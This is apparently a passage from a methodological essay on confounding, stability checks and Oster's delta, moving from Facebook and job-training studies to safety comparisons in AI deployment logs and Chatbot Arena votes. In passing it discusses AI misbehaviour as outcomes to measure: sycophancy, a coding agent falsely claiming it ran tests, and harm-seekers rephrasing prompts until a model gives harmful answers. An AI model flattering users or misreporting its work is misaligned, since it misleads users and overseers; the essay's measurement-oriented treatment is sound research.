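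Eckles and Bakshy also divided the sites into five groups by how many people had shared links from them before the study. In the least popular group, the observational estimates were all similar and all biased, even with thousands of covariates. An analyst looking only at these sites would not have detected the bias by checking whether the estimates were stable. The regression included same-site sharing, but it was zero for nearly everyone, so it could not separate interested users from the rest.

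### Facebook advertisements

Advertisements are harder because the platform chooses who sees them. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 Facebook experiments that each randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, who could see the ad, and a control group, who could not. They imitated an advertiser without a control group by comparing people in the test group who saw the ad with others in that group who didn't.

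They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including users' interests, their past purchases and Facebook's prediction of how they would respond to the ad. They reported each effect as *lift*, the percentage by which the ad raised an outcome among people who saw it. For outcomes such as purchases, the median lift was 5% in the experiments but 24% with the better of two adjustment methods. For outcomes such as page views, it was 29% in the experiments and 83% after adjustment.

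In about four fifths of cases, the better adjustment method came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did. But it removed at least 80% of the bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of outcome.

These figures compare full adjustment with none. An earlier comparison of 15 Facebook experiments, which Gordon and colleagues build on, added covariates in four nested steps. The first step used profile information, such as age, gender and number of friends. The next three added, in turn, census data about the user's neighbourhood, recent activity on Facebook, and a score that Facebook uses to find people similar to an advertiser's desired customers. The table shows the estimated percentage lift in purchases for five of the campaigns.

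| Campaign | Unadjusted | Profile | + census | + activity | + targeting score | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer A | 316 | 145 | 131 | 143 | 95 | 73 |
| Retailer B | 233 | 111 | 110 | 82 | 82 | 1 |
| Retailer C | 126 | −10 | −9 | −10 | −13 | 2 |
| Online shop A | 392 | 29 | 31 | 38 | 7 | 9 |
| Online shop B | 678 | 418 | 443 | 463 | 316 | 450 |

For retailer A, the three middle estimates are close together and about twice the true lift. Retailer C's adjusted estimates are similar to each other but have the wrong sign. Online shop B's estimates are stable and about right until the last step, when adding the most informative covariate lowers the estimate to well below the experimental result, although that experiment was imprecise.

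The 14 campaigns that measured purchases allow a rough test of the stability check. In 11 of them, adding nearly 40 census variables to the profile information changed the estimate by about 10% or less. Only one of those 11 stable estimates was comfortably inside its experiment's 95% confidence interval, and two more were at the edge. Of the three estimates that moved further, one was inside. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that stable estimates were more accurate.

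### Job training

The best-known comparison is LaLonde's 1986 study of an American job training programme, which Imbens and Xu (2024) revisit in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The programme served people with very poor job prospects, including men who were former drug addicts, former offenders or school dropouts. A randomized experiment showed that it raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde replaced the experimental control group with men from two national surveys and tried seven regression methods.

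With the experimental data, all seven estimates were similar. With the survey data, they varied widely and were often large and negative, so in this case the stability check would have correctly cast doubt on the survey estimates. The men in the experiment were hardly comparable to the men in the surveys, since they had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the surveys.

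In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reanalysed data on the men whose 1974 earnings were also available. These men made up only 62% of LaLonde's training group, and the experimental estimate for them was $1,794, twice the original. Dehejia and Wahba discarded survey respondents who did not resemble the trainees and matched the rest using propensity scores. Their estimates were close to $1,794 and changed little with the choice of comparison group or the form of the propensity score model. But the results depended heavily on which men were included, as Eckles and Bakshy note in reviewing the debate.

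Imbens and Xu found that a range of modern methods give similar estimates once the trainees and the comparison men *overlap*, meaning that there are comparison men similar to each kind of trainee. They then ran *placebo tests*, which estimate a treatment's effect on something it can't have affected, in this case earnings in 1975, before the training started. A non-zero estimate suggests hidden confounding, and their estimates were generally non-zero.

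The agreement between methods therefore showed only that they adjusted for the measured differences in much the same way. Some estimates also came close to the experimental result, but this supports them less than it seems to, because the placebo tests suggest that the estimates relied on a false assumption.

### Flu vaccine and deaths among older people

Adjustment can also move an estimate away from the truth. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people aged 65 and over in Manitoba, Canada, from 2000–01 to 2005–06. The health records covered about 140,000 people. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, place of residence, earlier vaccinations, medical visits and existing illnesses. These adjustments consistently made the vaccine look more effective.

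But the vaccine looked even more effective before each flu season, when there was little flu for it to prevent. It also appeared to reduce deaths from all causes more than hospital admissions for respiratory illness, although a flu vaccine should reduce those admissions more. So the unadjusted estimates already exaggerated the benefit, and adjustment exaggerated it further.

*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, describes two biases that could explain this. People with chronic illnesses are more likely to get vaccinated, which makes the vaccine look worse than it is. Analysts can adjust for much of this bias because medical records contain diagnoses. But among people with similar records, the healthier ones are more likely to get vaccinated, which makes the vaccine look better than it is, and records capture this difference in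 health poorly. Adjustment therefore removes a bias that was offsetting some of the second one. Nearly half the studies in the review still showed a statistically significant apparent effect outside the flu season after adjustment.

The available experimental benchmark is indirect. According to *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations*, the only large placebo-controlled trial in people aged 60 and over found that vaccination prevented 58% of confirmed flu illness. Observational studies of American health plan members found 47% fewer deaths from any cause among those vaccinated. Since the systematic review puts flu's share of deaths in this age group at under 10%, a vaccine that prevented 58% of flu deaths would reduce total deaths by less than 6%. The trial covered a single season and did not measure the effect on deaths,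 but these limitations cannot explain the gap between 6% and 47%.

### What the covariates recorded

Estimates were most clearly both stable and correct in randomized data, such as LaLonde's seven regressions and the AIDS trial that Loh and Vansteelandt reanalysed. In the observational data, stable estimates were sometimes right but often wrong, and what the added covariates measured seems to have mattered more than their number.

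The largest improvement in the link-sharing study came from a covariate that helped explain why some users saw a link and others didn't. A person's interest in a site affects both what they share and who their friends are, and so which links appear in their feed. Age and gender are only weakly related to that interest. Similarly, a neighbourhood's census data does little to explain why Facebook showed an ad to one resident and not another, which is probably why adding it rarely changed the estimates.

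Recording one reason for treatment is not enough if there are several. People have to open Facebook to see its ads, so recent activity affects who sees them. For retailer B, adjusting for activity lowered the estimated lift from 110% to 82%, and it stayed there with further adjustment, although the true lift was about 1%. Whether someone sees an ad also depends on who else is bidding for their attention and what Facebook predicts about them at that moment. Gordon and colleagues had Facebook's prediction for each user, but only from the first time the ad competed to be shown to that user. Facebook kept updating its predictions during the campaign and typically didn't store the details of each auction. Gordon and colleagues therefore describe the failure as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem".

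How well the covariates predict treatment is not a reliable check either. In the 663 experiments, better prediction of who saw the ad was associated with smaller errors for one adjustment method but not for the other. A covariate that predicts treatment well may be an instrument rather than a confounder. Errors were larger for campaigns aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser, perhaps because the reason for showing them the ad was closely tied to their chance of buying.

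In an AI deployment log, the nearest equivalent to same-site sharing would be a user's earlier requests of the same kind. Country and browser language are more like the census data. This request history would have the same weakness that same-site sharing has on unpopular sites, because it would be missing for new users and new kinds of misuse.

### How representative are these cases?

We can't tell from these studies how often a stable estimate is right in general. They cover only settings where someone could run an experiment, but analysts need the stability check most when an experiment isn't possible. Eckles and Bakshy note that reviews of such comparisons mostly cover studies of job training and other educational programmes. Their own study covers millions of links, but only one kind of behaviour on one platform.

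Gordon and colleagues drew the 663 advertising experiments at random from Facebook's large American experiments, so the sample is less selective than most. But advertisers who run experiments may differ from those who don't, and each test group had at least a million users. For job training, researchers have reused one small dataset for decades while knowing the experimental result, so a method may reproduce that result partly because researchers made choices with it in mind.

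Some apparent successes had no detectable bias to remove. In two studies with 445 and 202 participants, researchers randomly split people into a group that was assigned an exercise in mathematics or vocabulary and a group that could choose between them. The researchers concluded that adjusting for the right covariates brought the non-random estimates close to the experimental ones. But Eckles and Bakshy point out that even the unadjusted estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the experimental ones. The participants were also students choosing between two short exercises, without the differences in cost, awareness and motive that affect most real choices.

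Some apparent failures are also ambiguous, because an observational estimate can differ from an experimental one for reasons other than confounding. In a study of cash payments to poor families in Mexico, part of the gap arose because the two datasets used different survey questions. In the Facebook comparisons, both groups came from the same platform and their outcomes were measured in the same way, so confounding is a more likely explanation for the stable but wrong estimates.

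## What can confound a safety comparison in AI logs

In the link-sharing study, the most useful covariate came close to recording why people saw a link. A deployment log that keeps its text can come closer to recording why a model gave an answer, because the prompt largely determines the answer. For some safety outcomes, holding a model's entire input fixed would remove all confounding by users. Real logs don't fully allow this, and some errors in safety comparisons are unrelated to users.

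### Three kinds of outcome

Some outcomes are properties of the answer itself. A grader can read an answer and tell whether it contains instructions for making a weapon. A false claim about tool use, such as a coding assistant saying it ran tests when it didn't, is also a property of the answer, but the grader needs the record of tool calls to spot it.

Other outcomes are users' judgments, such as a thumbs-up, a complaint or a choice between two answers. An analyst might also want to measure later harm, for instance whether someone took a dangerous dose of a drug after reading an answer.

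The same safety concern can be a property of the answer or a later harm, depending on how the analyst defines it. For example, a painkiller dose that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a child. If graders judge the answer by what the prompt says, its safety is a property of the answer. The outcome is later harm if the answer counts as harmful only when the reader really was a child, because that fact may not appear in the text.

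### Why the full input is enough for properties of the answer

The argument has five steps:

1. A language model computes its answer from its input and some random numbers. The input is everything the model receives, including the user's message, the earlier conversation, the operator's instructions and any attached files.
2. The user's intentions, mood and skill are not part of that computation. They can affect the answer only by changing the input or by changing which model receives it.
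3. If two people send the same model exactly the same input, their answers therefore come from the same distribution.
4. A grader who reads only the input and the answer will, on average, label those answers the same way.
5. So when two models receive identical inputs, a difference in their harm rates can't come from their users.

The impact of every hidden user trait in the omitted variable bias formula is then zero, so its imbalance doesn't matter. Harm-seekers in the two-model example get more harmful answers because they write different prompts. A novelist and a poisoner who paste the same question into the same model have the same chance of a harmful answer.

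For verdicts, the argument fails at the fourth step because the user gives the label. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) includes a version of the first three steps in its formal assumptions. It gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, who may choose a model known for it and also rate that model's answers more highly.

Suppose an old model and a new model give identical answers. Generous users approve of 90% of them and strict users approve of 60%. If generous users make up 70% of the new model's traffic and 40% of the old one's, approval is 81% for the new model and 72% for the old. Holding the text of every prompt fixed would not remove this false nine-point gap.

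User intent can also confound comparisons of later harm. A novelist and a poisoner may receive the same answer, but only the poisoner is likely to hurt someone with it. If poisoners prefer the new model, it will seem to cause more poisonings, even among users who sent identical prompts.

### Inputs that the log doesn't hold

The argument works only if "full input" means everything the model received. Some chatbots keep notes on a user's earlier conversations and add them to later inputs. If the log stores only what the user typed, two prompts that look identical may have reached the model with very different notes attached. The user's earlier conversations then affect the answer in a way the analyst can't see.

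System prompts, the instructions an operator or app developer puts before the user's message, can matter more than the choice of model. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes. A judge model scored their answers to 350 provocative prompts from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). A short instruction to put truth before agreement reduced the mean score by 1.05, from 2.21 to 1.16. Without any such instruction, the largest difference between two generations of Gemini was 0.74.

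Suppose two models are equally sycophantic, but 60% of the new model's logged traffic comes from apps with that instruction, compared with 30% of the old model's. The new model would look about 0.3 points less sycophantic. App developers would have caused the difference, so no amount of information about users would explain it.

The model may also receive something other than what the user wrote. By default, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 had another model rewrite each prompt without showing the user. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people tried to reproduce a target image, and this rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over its predecessor. If every user of a model gets the same rewriting, it is part of the treatment, and the comparison is between two products. If only some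 users get it, the log should include the rewritten text.

Routing, in which software decides which model answers each request, is less of a threat than it looks. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe a router that sends harder prompts to a larger model, which makes the larger model look worse than it is. They consider it unresolved whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to correct for this.

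That doubt is justified for user ratings, which are among the outcomes they consider. Adjusting for the full input is enough when the outcome is a property of the answer, even if the router also uses server load or account age, since neither changes what a given model does with a given input. But if the router always sends the same prompt to the same model, the analyst has no matching prompts to compare across models.

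Confounding is harder to adjust for when agents use tools. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the first input may be a single sentence, while most of the relevant information is in files the agent opens later. Jin and Syrgkanis note that the difficulty of a codebase may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the fix works. It could also affect honesty, because an agent that can't get the tests to pass has more opportunity to claim falsely that they passed. To adjust for this, the operator would need a copy of the files as they were at the start. The agent's record of what it read is a poor substitute, because the model chose which files to open.

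Filters outside the model can let differences between users confound the comparison. If an operator applies a stricter output filter to accounts with past violations, the same input can lead to different delivered answers depending on who sent it. Grading the unfiltered answer avoids this problem, if the log keeps that version.

Ordinary storage decisions can also remove information the model had when it answered. An operator might delete attachments after a month, cut off long conversations, or redact names and addresses. The OpenRouter records contain no text at all, so an analyst can't apply the full-input argument to them.

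### Adjusting for a summary of the text

Even when the logs record every input, the analyst can't rely on comparing identical prompts, because long prompts rarely repeat word for word. Many of the exact repeats are probably greetings and other short messages that provide little information about harm.

Giving a statistical model the whole text doesn't solve this. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated data in which one hidden factor influenced treatment, and treated and untreated cases overlapped well on that factor. The analyst could see only the factor's many word-like traces. As the number of traces grew, more of the estimated propensity scores fell below 0.03 or rose above 0.97, as if the two groups barely overlapped.

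A prompt in a chat log that mentions a model by name reveals which model received it, but the name may be unrelated to harm. Adjusting for the name would then be like adjusting for an instrument, which makes any remaining bias worse.

Analysts adjust for a summary of the text. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020), a review of such studies, describes two approaches. Some researchers name a confounder in advance, such as a person's occupation, and measure it with a word list or a trained classifier. Others compress the text into topics or a list of numbers and assume the compressed version keeps everything relevant.

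Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that a numerical summary of a text can omit facts that were never in the text, such as who wrote it, and can also lose information in the text that a human reader would notice. If the text is the whole input, then by the full-input argument only the information lost from the text can confound a comparison of answer properties. Missing facts about the user can also confound comparisons of verdicts and later harm.

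The choice of summary can change the result. In *Adjusting for Confounders with Text*, Weld, West and colleagues (2020) compared the commonly used methods on data modelled on earlier social media studies and found that the methods gave different results.

The two-model example shows what a good summary can do. Suppose the operator runs a classifier that catches 80% of harm-seekers' prompts and never flags anyone else's. Among flagged prompts, both models give harmful answers 5% of the time, so the gap there is zero. Among unflagged prompts, missed harm-seekers are 2.2% of the new model's traffic and 0.4% of the old one's. The harm rates are therefore 0.207% and 0.120%, a gap of 0.087 points. Since 95.2% of all prompts are unflagged, the overall adjusted gap is

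0.952 × 0.087 = 0.08 points.

Adjusting for country, browser language and hour of day had left the gap at 0.39, and nothing indicated that one more covariate could remove four fifths of it.

| Adjustment | New model minus old, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Country, browser language, hour of day | 0.39 |
| Classifier that catches 80% of harm-seekers' prompts, no false alarms | 0.08 |
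| Same, but it also flags 2% of ordinary prompts | 0.20 |
| No false alarms, but the prompts it misses are the most successful ones | 0.25 |

The benefit shrinks quickly in the last two rows. Ordinary prompts outnumber harm-seekers' prompts by almost 16 to 1, so even a 2% false-alarm rate puts many ordinary prompts in the flagged group. Harm-seekers then account for 82% of the flagged prompts sent to the new model but 45% of those sent to the old one, so the comparison within that group is confounded again.

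In the final row, harm-seekers who disguise their requests are harder to catch and more likely to succeed. The missed prompts get a harmful answer 15% of the time and the caught ones 2.5%. The classifier still catches 80% of harm-seeking prompts, and the average rate of harmful answers to them is still 5%, but three times as much bias remains.

*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for this leftover bias. In the paper's medical setting, patients' descriptions of their symptoms contain only part of the information that affects treatment and recovery. If the treatment has no effect, the bias among cases with the same text is the average risk of the treated cases minus the average risk of the untreated ones. The 0.087 above is this difference.

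An analyst who knows a classifier's error rates can correct for them. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification* (2024) does this with a language model that infers from doctors' notes whether patients smoke. The correction assumes that the model's errors don't depend on patients' other characteristics, and that the model is as accurate on the notes under study as on the separate set used to test it. In AI logs, disguised prompts would violate an assumption like the first, and a classifier tested on a public set of harmful prompts may do worse on real ones.

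Zhang and Cai propose a partial test of whether a summary is good enough. The analyst predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the summary, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. If they are, the summary has lost something important. If they aren't, the summary may still have lost something. Zhang and Cai also warn that their assumptions suit continuous outcomes better than yes-or-no labels like "harmful".

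### Later turns are partly the model's doing

All of this applies to text written before the model's first answer. What a user writes afterwards depends partly on the model, so it can't be included among the covariates, which must predate the treatment.

Jahani and colleagues measured how much users change their prompts in response to a better model. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to image generators without telling them which one they had, and gave each at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture. People with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people with DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts in response to the better model. An analyst who held the prompts fixed would have missed about half the effect of giving people DALL-E 3.

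Conversation length can mislead even more. Suppose harm-seekers keep rephrasing a request until they get a harmful answer or have tried ten times. Each attempt succeeds with probability 5% on the old model and 20% on the new one, and a coin flip decides who gets which model. The share of harm-seekers who eventually succeed is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% on the old model, and 1 − 0.80¹⁰ = 89% on the new one.

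The new model actually raises this share by 49 points, but adjusting for conversation length hides most of that effect. Every conversation that ended before the tenth attempt ended in success, whichever model was answering, so the gap at each of those lengths is zero. The models differ only in ten-attempt conversations, 20% against 5%, and these make up 38% of the total. The adjusted gap is therefore 0.38 × 15, or about 6 points.

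Statistics alone won't reveal the mistake, because length is associated with both the model and the outcome, as a confounder would be. *A simulation study on matched case-control designs* likewise notes that in medical data, a variable that the exposure affects is hard to tell from a confounder by its associations, and that matching on it can bias the result. Timing is a better guide, because a model can't affect anything that happened before the user had access to it.

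Even the first message may fail this standard when users know which model they have. For example, someone who has learned that the new model handles long documents may open with one. An analyst who wants to know which model is safer on the same prompts should hold the first message fixed. Predicting how total harm would change if everyone switched requires letting prompts change as people adapt.

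### Rare outcomes and the maximum R-squared

In the two-model example, users' intentions create the entire false gap but explain only about 3.5% of the variance in harmful answers. The variance that a yes-or-no confounder explains is its squared impact multiplied by the shares of people with and without it:

0.049² × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.000135.

The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome is its rate multiplied by one minus its rate, here 0.00394 × 0.99606 = 0.00392. Dividing the earlier figure by this total variance gives 3.45%.

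This makes Oster's method hard to use, even with good covariates. Adding the classifier with no false alarms and random misses to a linear regression lowers the estimated gap from 0.392 to 0.084 points and raises R-squared from 0.10% to 2.73%. Delta is exactly 1, because the prompts that the classifier misses are related to model choice in the same way as those it catches. With these values fixed, the method's corrected estimate depends only on the maximum R-squared.

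| Assumed maximum R-squared | Adjusted gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3.45% (the true value) | 0.00 |
| 3.55% (the 1.3 rule) | −0.01 |
| 10% | −0.77 |
| 100% | −11.3 |

With the maximum set to its true value, the formula gives exactly the right answer. A maximum of 10%, which might seem low to someone used to wage regressions, makes the new model look far safer than the old one. A maximum of 100% gives an impossible result, a fall of 11 points from a harm rate below 0.2%. The 1.3 rule does well here only because this classifier already captures most of what intent can explain.

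The log doesn't show what the maximum should be. If every harm-seeking prompt has a 5% chance of success, no confounder could explain much more than 3.5% of the variance. If instead one such prompt in twenty always works and the others never do, the harm rates would be the same, but someone who knew which prompts worked could explain about 76% of the variance. Running each prompt several times would distinguish the two cases, but an operator who can do that could replay the prompts through both models instead.

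### Graders that err differently by model

Suppose now that two models are equally safe and have the same users, and that the grader is slightly worse at reading one of them. For any grader that gives yes-or-no labels, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the share of positive labels as

(true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Here, sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader labels harmful, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. Let both models give harmful answers 0.4% of the time, and let the grader catch 90% of them. Its false-positive rate is 0.3% for the new model and 0.1% for the old one, perhaps because the new model's refusals describe the danger in more detail. The labelled rates are then

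0.36% + 0.30% = 0.66% and 0.36% + 0.10% = 0.46%.

The gap is 0.2 points, and all of it is grader error. If the error depends only on which model wrote the answer, adjusting for covariates won't change the gap, even if they include the full input. Assigning models at random wouldn't remove it either, because the error doesn't come from differences between users.

Harm is so rare here that even with a grader that is right about 99.7% of harmless answers, 45% of the new model's flagged answers are false alarms, compared with 22% of the old one's. People would have to label roughly 8,000 random harmless answers from each model to detect the difference. Checking flagged answers instead would take only a few hundred from each, but it wouldn't reveal harmful answers that the grader missed.

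Grader error can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Fiedler had two judge models mark answers to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known correct answers. Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind and the other's put it 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both models had answered the same questions, so there was no confounding by users.

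The usual correction estimates the judge's error rates from answers that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls these labels essential for removing the bias. But it also matters which model's answers people label. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the estimates worsened to −33.0 and −21.8 points. A different correction method, which used separate human labels for each model, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, at about 14 points.

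These judges were unusually poor at marking Gemma's biology answers, so the example is closer to a worst case than a typical one. Judge errors can also vary with prompt difficulty, a complication that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves to future work.

Keough's sycophancy audit shows how hard it can be to establish that a judge treats models alike. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight models tested and received the best average score. DeepSeek V3 rescored 582 answers and gave sycophancy scores 0.34 points lower on average, so Gemini was the stricter judge. A difference that was constant across models would not distort comparisons between them.

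An earlier version of the audit reported that the difference shrank for the newest generation, and cited this as a sign that the judge favoured its own generation. Keough later traced the drop to a separate batch of 200 answers from Gemini 3.0 Flash, where the difference was only 0.02 points. In the one batch that covered all three generations, the differences were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51 points.

This is decent evidence that the judge was equally strict with each generation, but the odd batch remains unexplained. If the judge really was half a point more lenient towards Flash than towards DeepSeek, the error would be two thirds of the biggest difference between generations.

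A judge's agreement with people can also look better than it is. On 73 answers, the judge and a small human panel reached the same yes-or-no verdict 96% of the time, but their severity scores correlated at only 0.23. The panel was Keough, three family members and one other person, so it can't settle which scores were right.

The audit's software could switch to another judge when the first reached its usage limit, and it didn't record which judge scored which answer. A similar change in a deployment log could confound a comparison of models. If the operator replaces the judge in June and most users move to the new model in July, the new judge will label most of the new model's answers. Recording the judge's version with every label lets the analyst adjust for it, as long as both judges have labelled answers from both models.

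Adjusting for features of the answer is riskier. In a sample of 1,200 answers, longer ones tended to get higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.18 overall and above 0.5 in two of the seven prompt categories. Keough can't tell whether judges react to length itself or longer answers contain more flattery. If longer answers do contain more flattery, holding length fixed would remove part of a real difference between models.

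### Conversations missing from the log

*Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, treats selection bias as separate from confounding and misclassification. Selection bias arises when the cases in the data differ systematically from the population the analyst wants to study, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

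Suppose a coin flip assigns users to the two models, so that harm-seekers make up 6% of each model's traffic. The new model's page has a prominent switch for opting out of data collection, and half of its harm-seekers use it. Nobody else opts out of either model's log. Harm-seekers are now only 3.1% of the new model's logged traffic, and its logged harm rate is 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for the old model, although the two models behave identically. The opt-outs create a false gap of 0.14 percentage points in a randomized comparison, and adjusting for covariates can remove it only if they identify harm-seekers among the people who stayed.

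If harm-seekers opted out equally often from both models, this comparison would show no false gap. But it would still cover a population with unusually few harm-seekers, so it could understate the effect of a new model that was more dangerous only when harm-seekers used it.

Operators and researchers remove conversations too. If an input filter blocks prompts before they reach the new model and doesn't log them, the logs will be missing the prompts most likely to cause trouble. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* leaves out addresses that look like shared networks, which is sensible for a study of individual users. But this may also exclude people who hide their location, and some of them may do so for reasons that matter to a safety comparison.

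Missing labels have the same effect as missing conversations. Frauen and colleagues note that people may be less likely to rate especially long or difficult examples, which can distort rankings of models. Automatic graders can fail just as selectively. Keough tried GPT-5 as an additional judge on 408 answers, and 193 of the requests returned errors. It failed on every answer in four prompt categories and on none in the category about praising the user's abilities, so Keough discarded its scores. Keeping only the successful requests would have left a sample made up mostly of one kind of prompt.

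An operator can look for these problems by counting how many conversations and labels are missing for each model and checking why. A difference in the rates of missing data is a warning, but equal rates offer only limited reassurance because the missing data may come from different kinds of users for each model.

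## Stability checks in studies of deployed AI

No published study seems to have applied the stability check to a graded safety property of a deployed AI system, such as its rate of harmful answers. Two studies from 2026 calculate Oster's delta for deployed AI, one for people's votes on chatbot answers and the other for which comments an AI search tool uses. The voting study is especially informative because its models never changed, so any apparent decline in them must have another cause.

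### Votes on frozen models

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The visitor learns the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 to examine whether people judged the same models more harshly over time.

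A *frozen model* is a model version known not to change over the study period. The researchers counted a model as frozen if it was a dated version that its company offers as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, or a downloadable model with a single published set of weights. They excluded names like gemini-pro, which a company can switch to a new model without notice. They then compared votes on the same pair of frozen models at different dates.

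Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The rise is also visible without a regression. People judged 14 of the pairs at least 50 times in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

One possible reason is that people started asking harder questions. The log contains no text, but it records each prompt's language, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned later. Adjusting for these lowered the trend to 1.63 points a month. Adding the prompt's length and whether the conversation had several turns lowered it to 1.57. Together, the adjustments reduced the estimate by only 8%, which most analysts would call stable.

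### A delta of 36 or of 0.2

The full set of controls raised R-squared within pairs from 0.001 to 0.020, so the 1.3 rule sets the maximum R-squared at 0.026. The study reports a delta of 35.9, meaning that selection on hidden prompt features would have to be about 36 times as strong as selection on the measured ones to explain the whole trend. This is weaker evidence than the size of the delta suggests, because the rule limits hidden features to explaining another 0.6% of the variance in votes.

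Oster's simple formula shows how much depends on this allowance. With a maximum of 0.050, the adjusted trend is

1.57 − 0.14 × 0.030 / 0.019 = 1.35 points a month,

and a delta of 7.1 would bring it to zero. The first four rows below come from the study's own table. The fifth matches a figure in its text, and the last follows from putting the rounded inputs into the formula.

| Maximum R-squared | Trend if delta is 1, points a month | Delta for zero trend |
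|---|---|---|
| 0.026 (the 1.3 rule) | 1.53 | 35.9 |
| 0.040 | 1.42 | 10.8 |
| 0.050 | 1.35 | 7.1 |
| 0.100 | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| 0.23 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | about −5.6 | 0.2 |

A maximum R-squared of 1 is unreasonable because votes depend partly on taste and chance, but 0.23 is more plausible. Suppose that a fifth of prompts are too hard for most models and get a "both are bad" vote 53% of the time, while the rest get one 8% of the time. The average is then 17%, and a regression that included an indicator for hard prompts would have an R-squared of about 0.23.

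The omitted variable bias formula gives a better idea of whether such prompts could explain the trend. Their impact is 45 points, so to produce a trend of 1.57, their share of all prompts would have had to grow by about 3.5 percentage points a month, or more than 50 over the 15 months of the study. The difficulty tags would also have had to miss most of that change. A delta of 1 therefore implies something quite implausible here, even though it sounds like a modest requirement.

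The study also has more direct evidence about prompts. For easy English prompts in single-turn conversations, with no code, mathematics or problem-solving, the trend was still 1.30 points a month. This result is more persuasive than the delta of 36 because it doesn't depend on a guess about how much hidden features could explain.

The deltas are also inexact, because the researchers obtained them by solving the simple formula for a trend of zero, the shortcut that Diegert and colleagues criticised in economics papers. The exact answer also depends on how much of the variation in voting dates the controls explain, which the study's table doesn't include. At a maximum of 0.050, the delta falls from 7.1 to about 6 if the controls explain 1% of that variation, and to about 3 if they explain 10%. The features of a prompt are probably only weakly related to the month in which someone wrote it,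 so the error is likely to be small here.

### The models stayed the same

Suppose a company sees people reject its model's answers more often every month. Its analysts adjust for the prompts, the trend hardly changes, and they calculate a delta of 36. They conclude that the model has got worse, perhaps because of some change in how the company runs it.

Attributing a rise in "both are bad" votes to a frozen model would be a mistake, and the Arena data would have led many companies to make it. Eighteen frozen models had enough votes to estimate a separate trend for each, and 17 of them showed a statistically significant rise in these votes. The average rise was 1.40 points a month. The trend was real, and the prompt controls correctly left most of it in place.

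The researchers argue that people became harder to satisfy as they got used to better AI. The log identifies voters by a scrambled version of their network address, so many of them can be followed over time. The trend within the same voter was 1.90 points a month. It was 2.30 points a month among votes that the same voter cast on the same pair more than a month apart, though there were only 11,642 such votes. Newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded vote for each month later that they arrived.

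However, people did not become worse at telling the answers apart. Among 2024 votes that chose one answer over the other, the stronger model's share had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13), and 92% of all votes took place that year. If voters had become careless, or if only the stronger models had deteriorated, that share should have fallen.

Some details fit the explanation less well. The share of "both are bad" votes jumped by 8.7 points around 7 August 2024, when a new top-rated model arrived and daily traffic rose by almost 30%. That looks more like a change in who was voting than in anyone's standards, though leaving out the final week only reduces the overall trend to 1.56 points a month. Comparing votes on identical prompts would also help, but the log contains no text. The nearest substitute is the set of prompts flagged as frequently repeated. Their trend was 1.61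 points a month, with a standard error of 0.96, so the true trend could be zero.

### Frozen models as a reference

An analyst can remove most of the drift without knowing what caused it. For each of the 18 models, the researchers estimated how "both are bad" votes changed from month to month using only pairs without that model. They then subtracted these month effects from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell by 86%, from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

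This worked where the prompt controls failed because the voters' standards were changing, and the prompt controls contained almost no information about those standards. Controlling for more details of the prompts would probably have left the estimate stable again.

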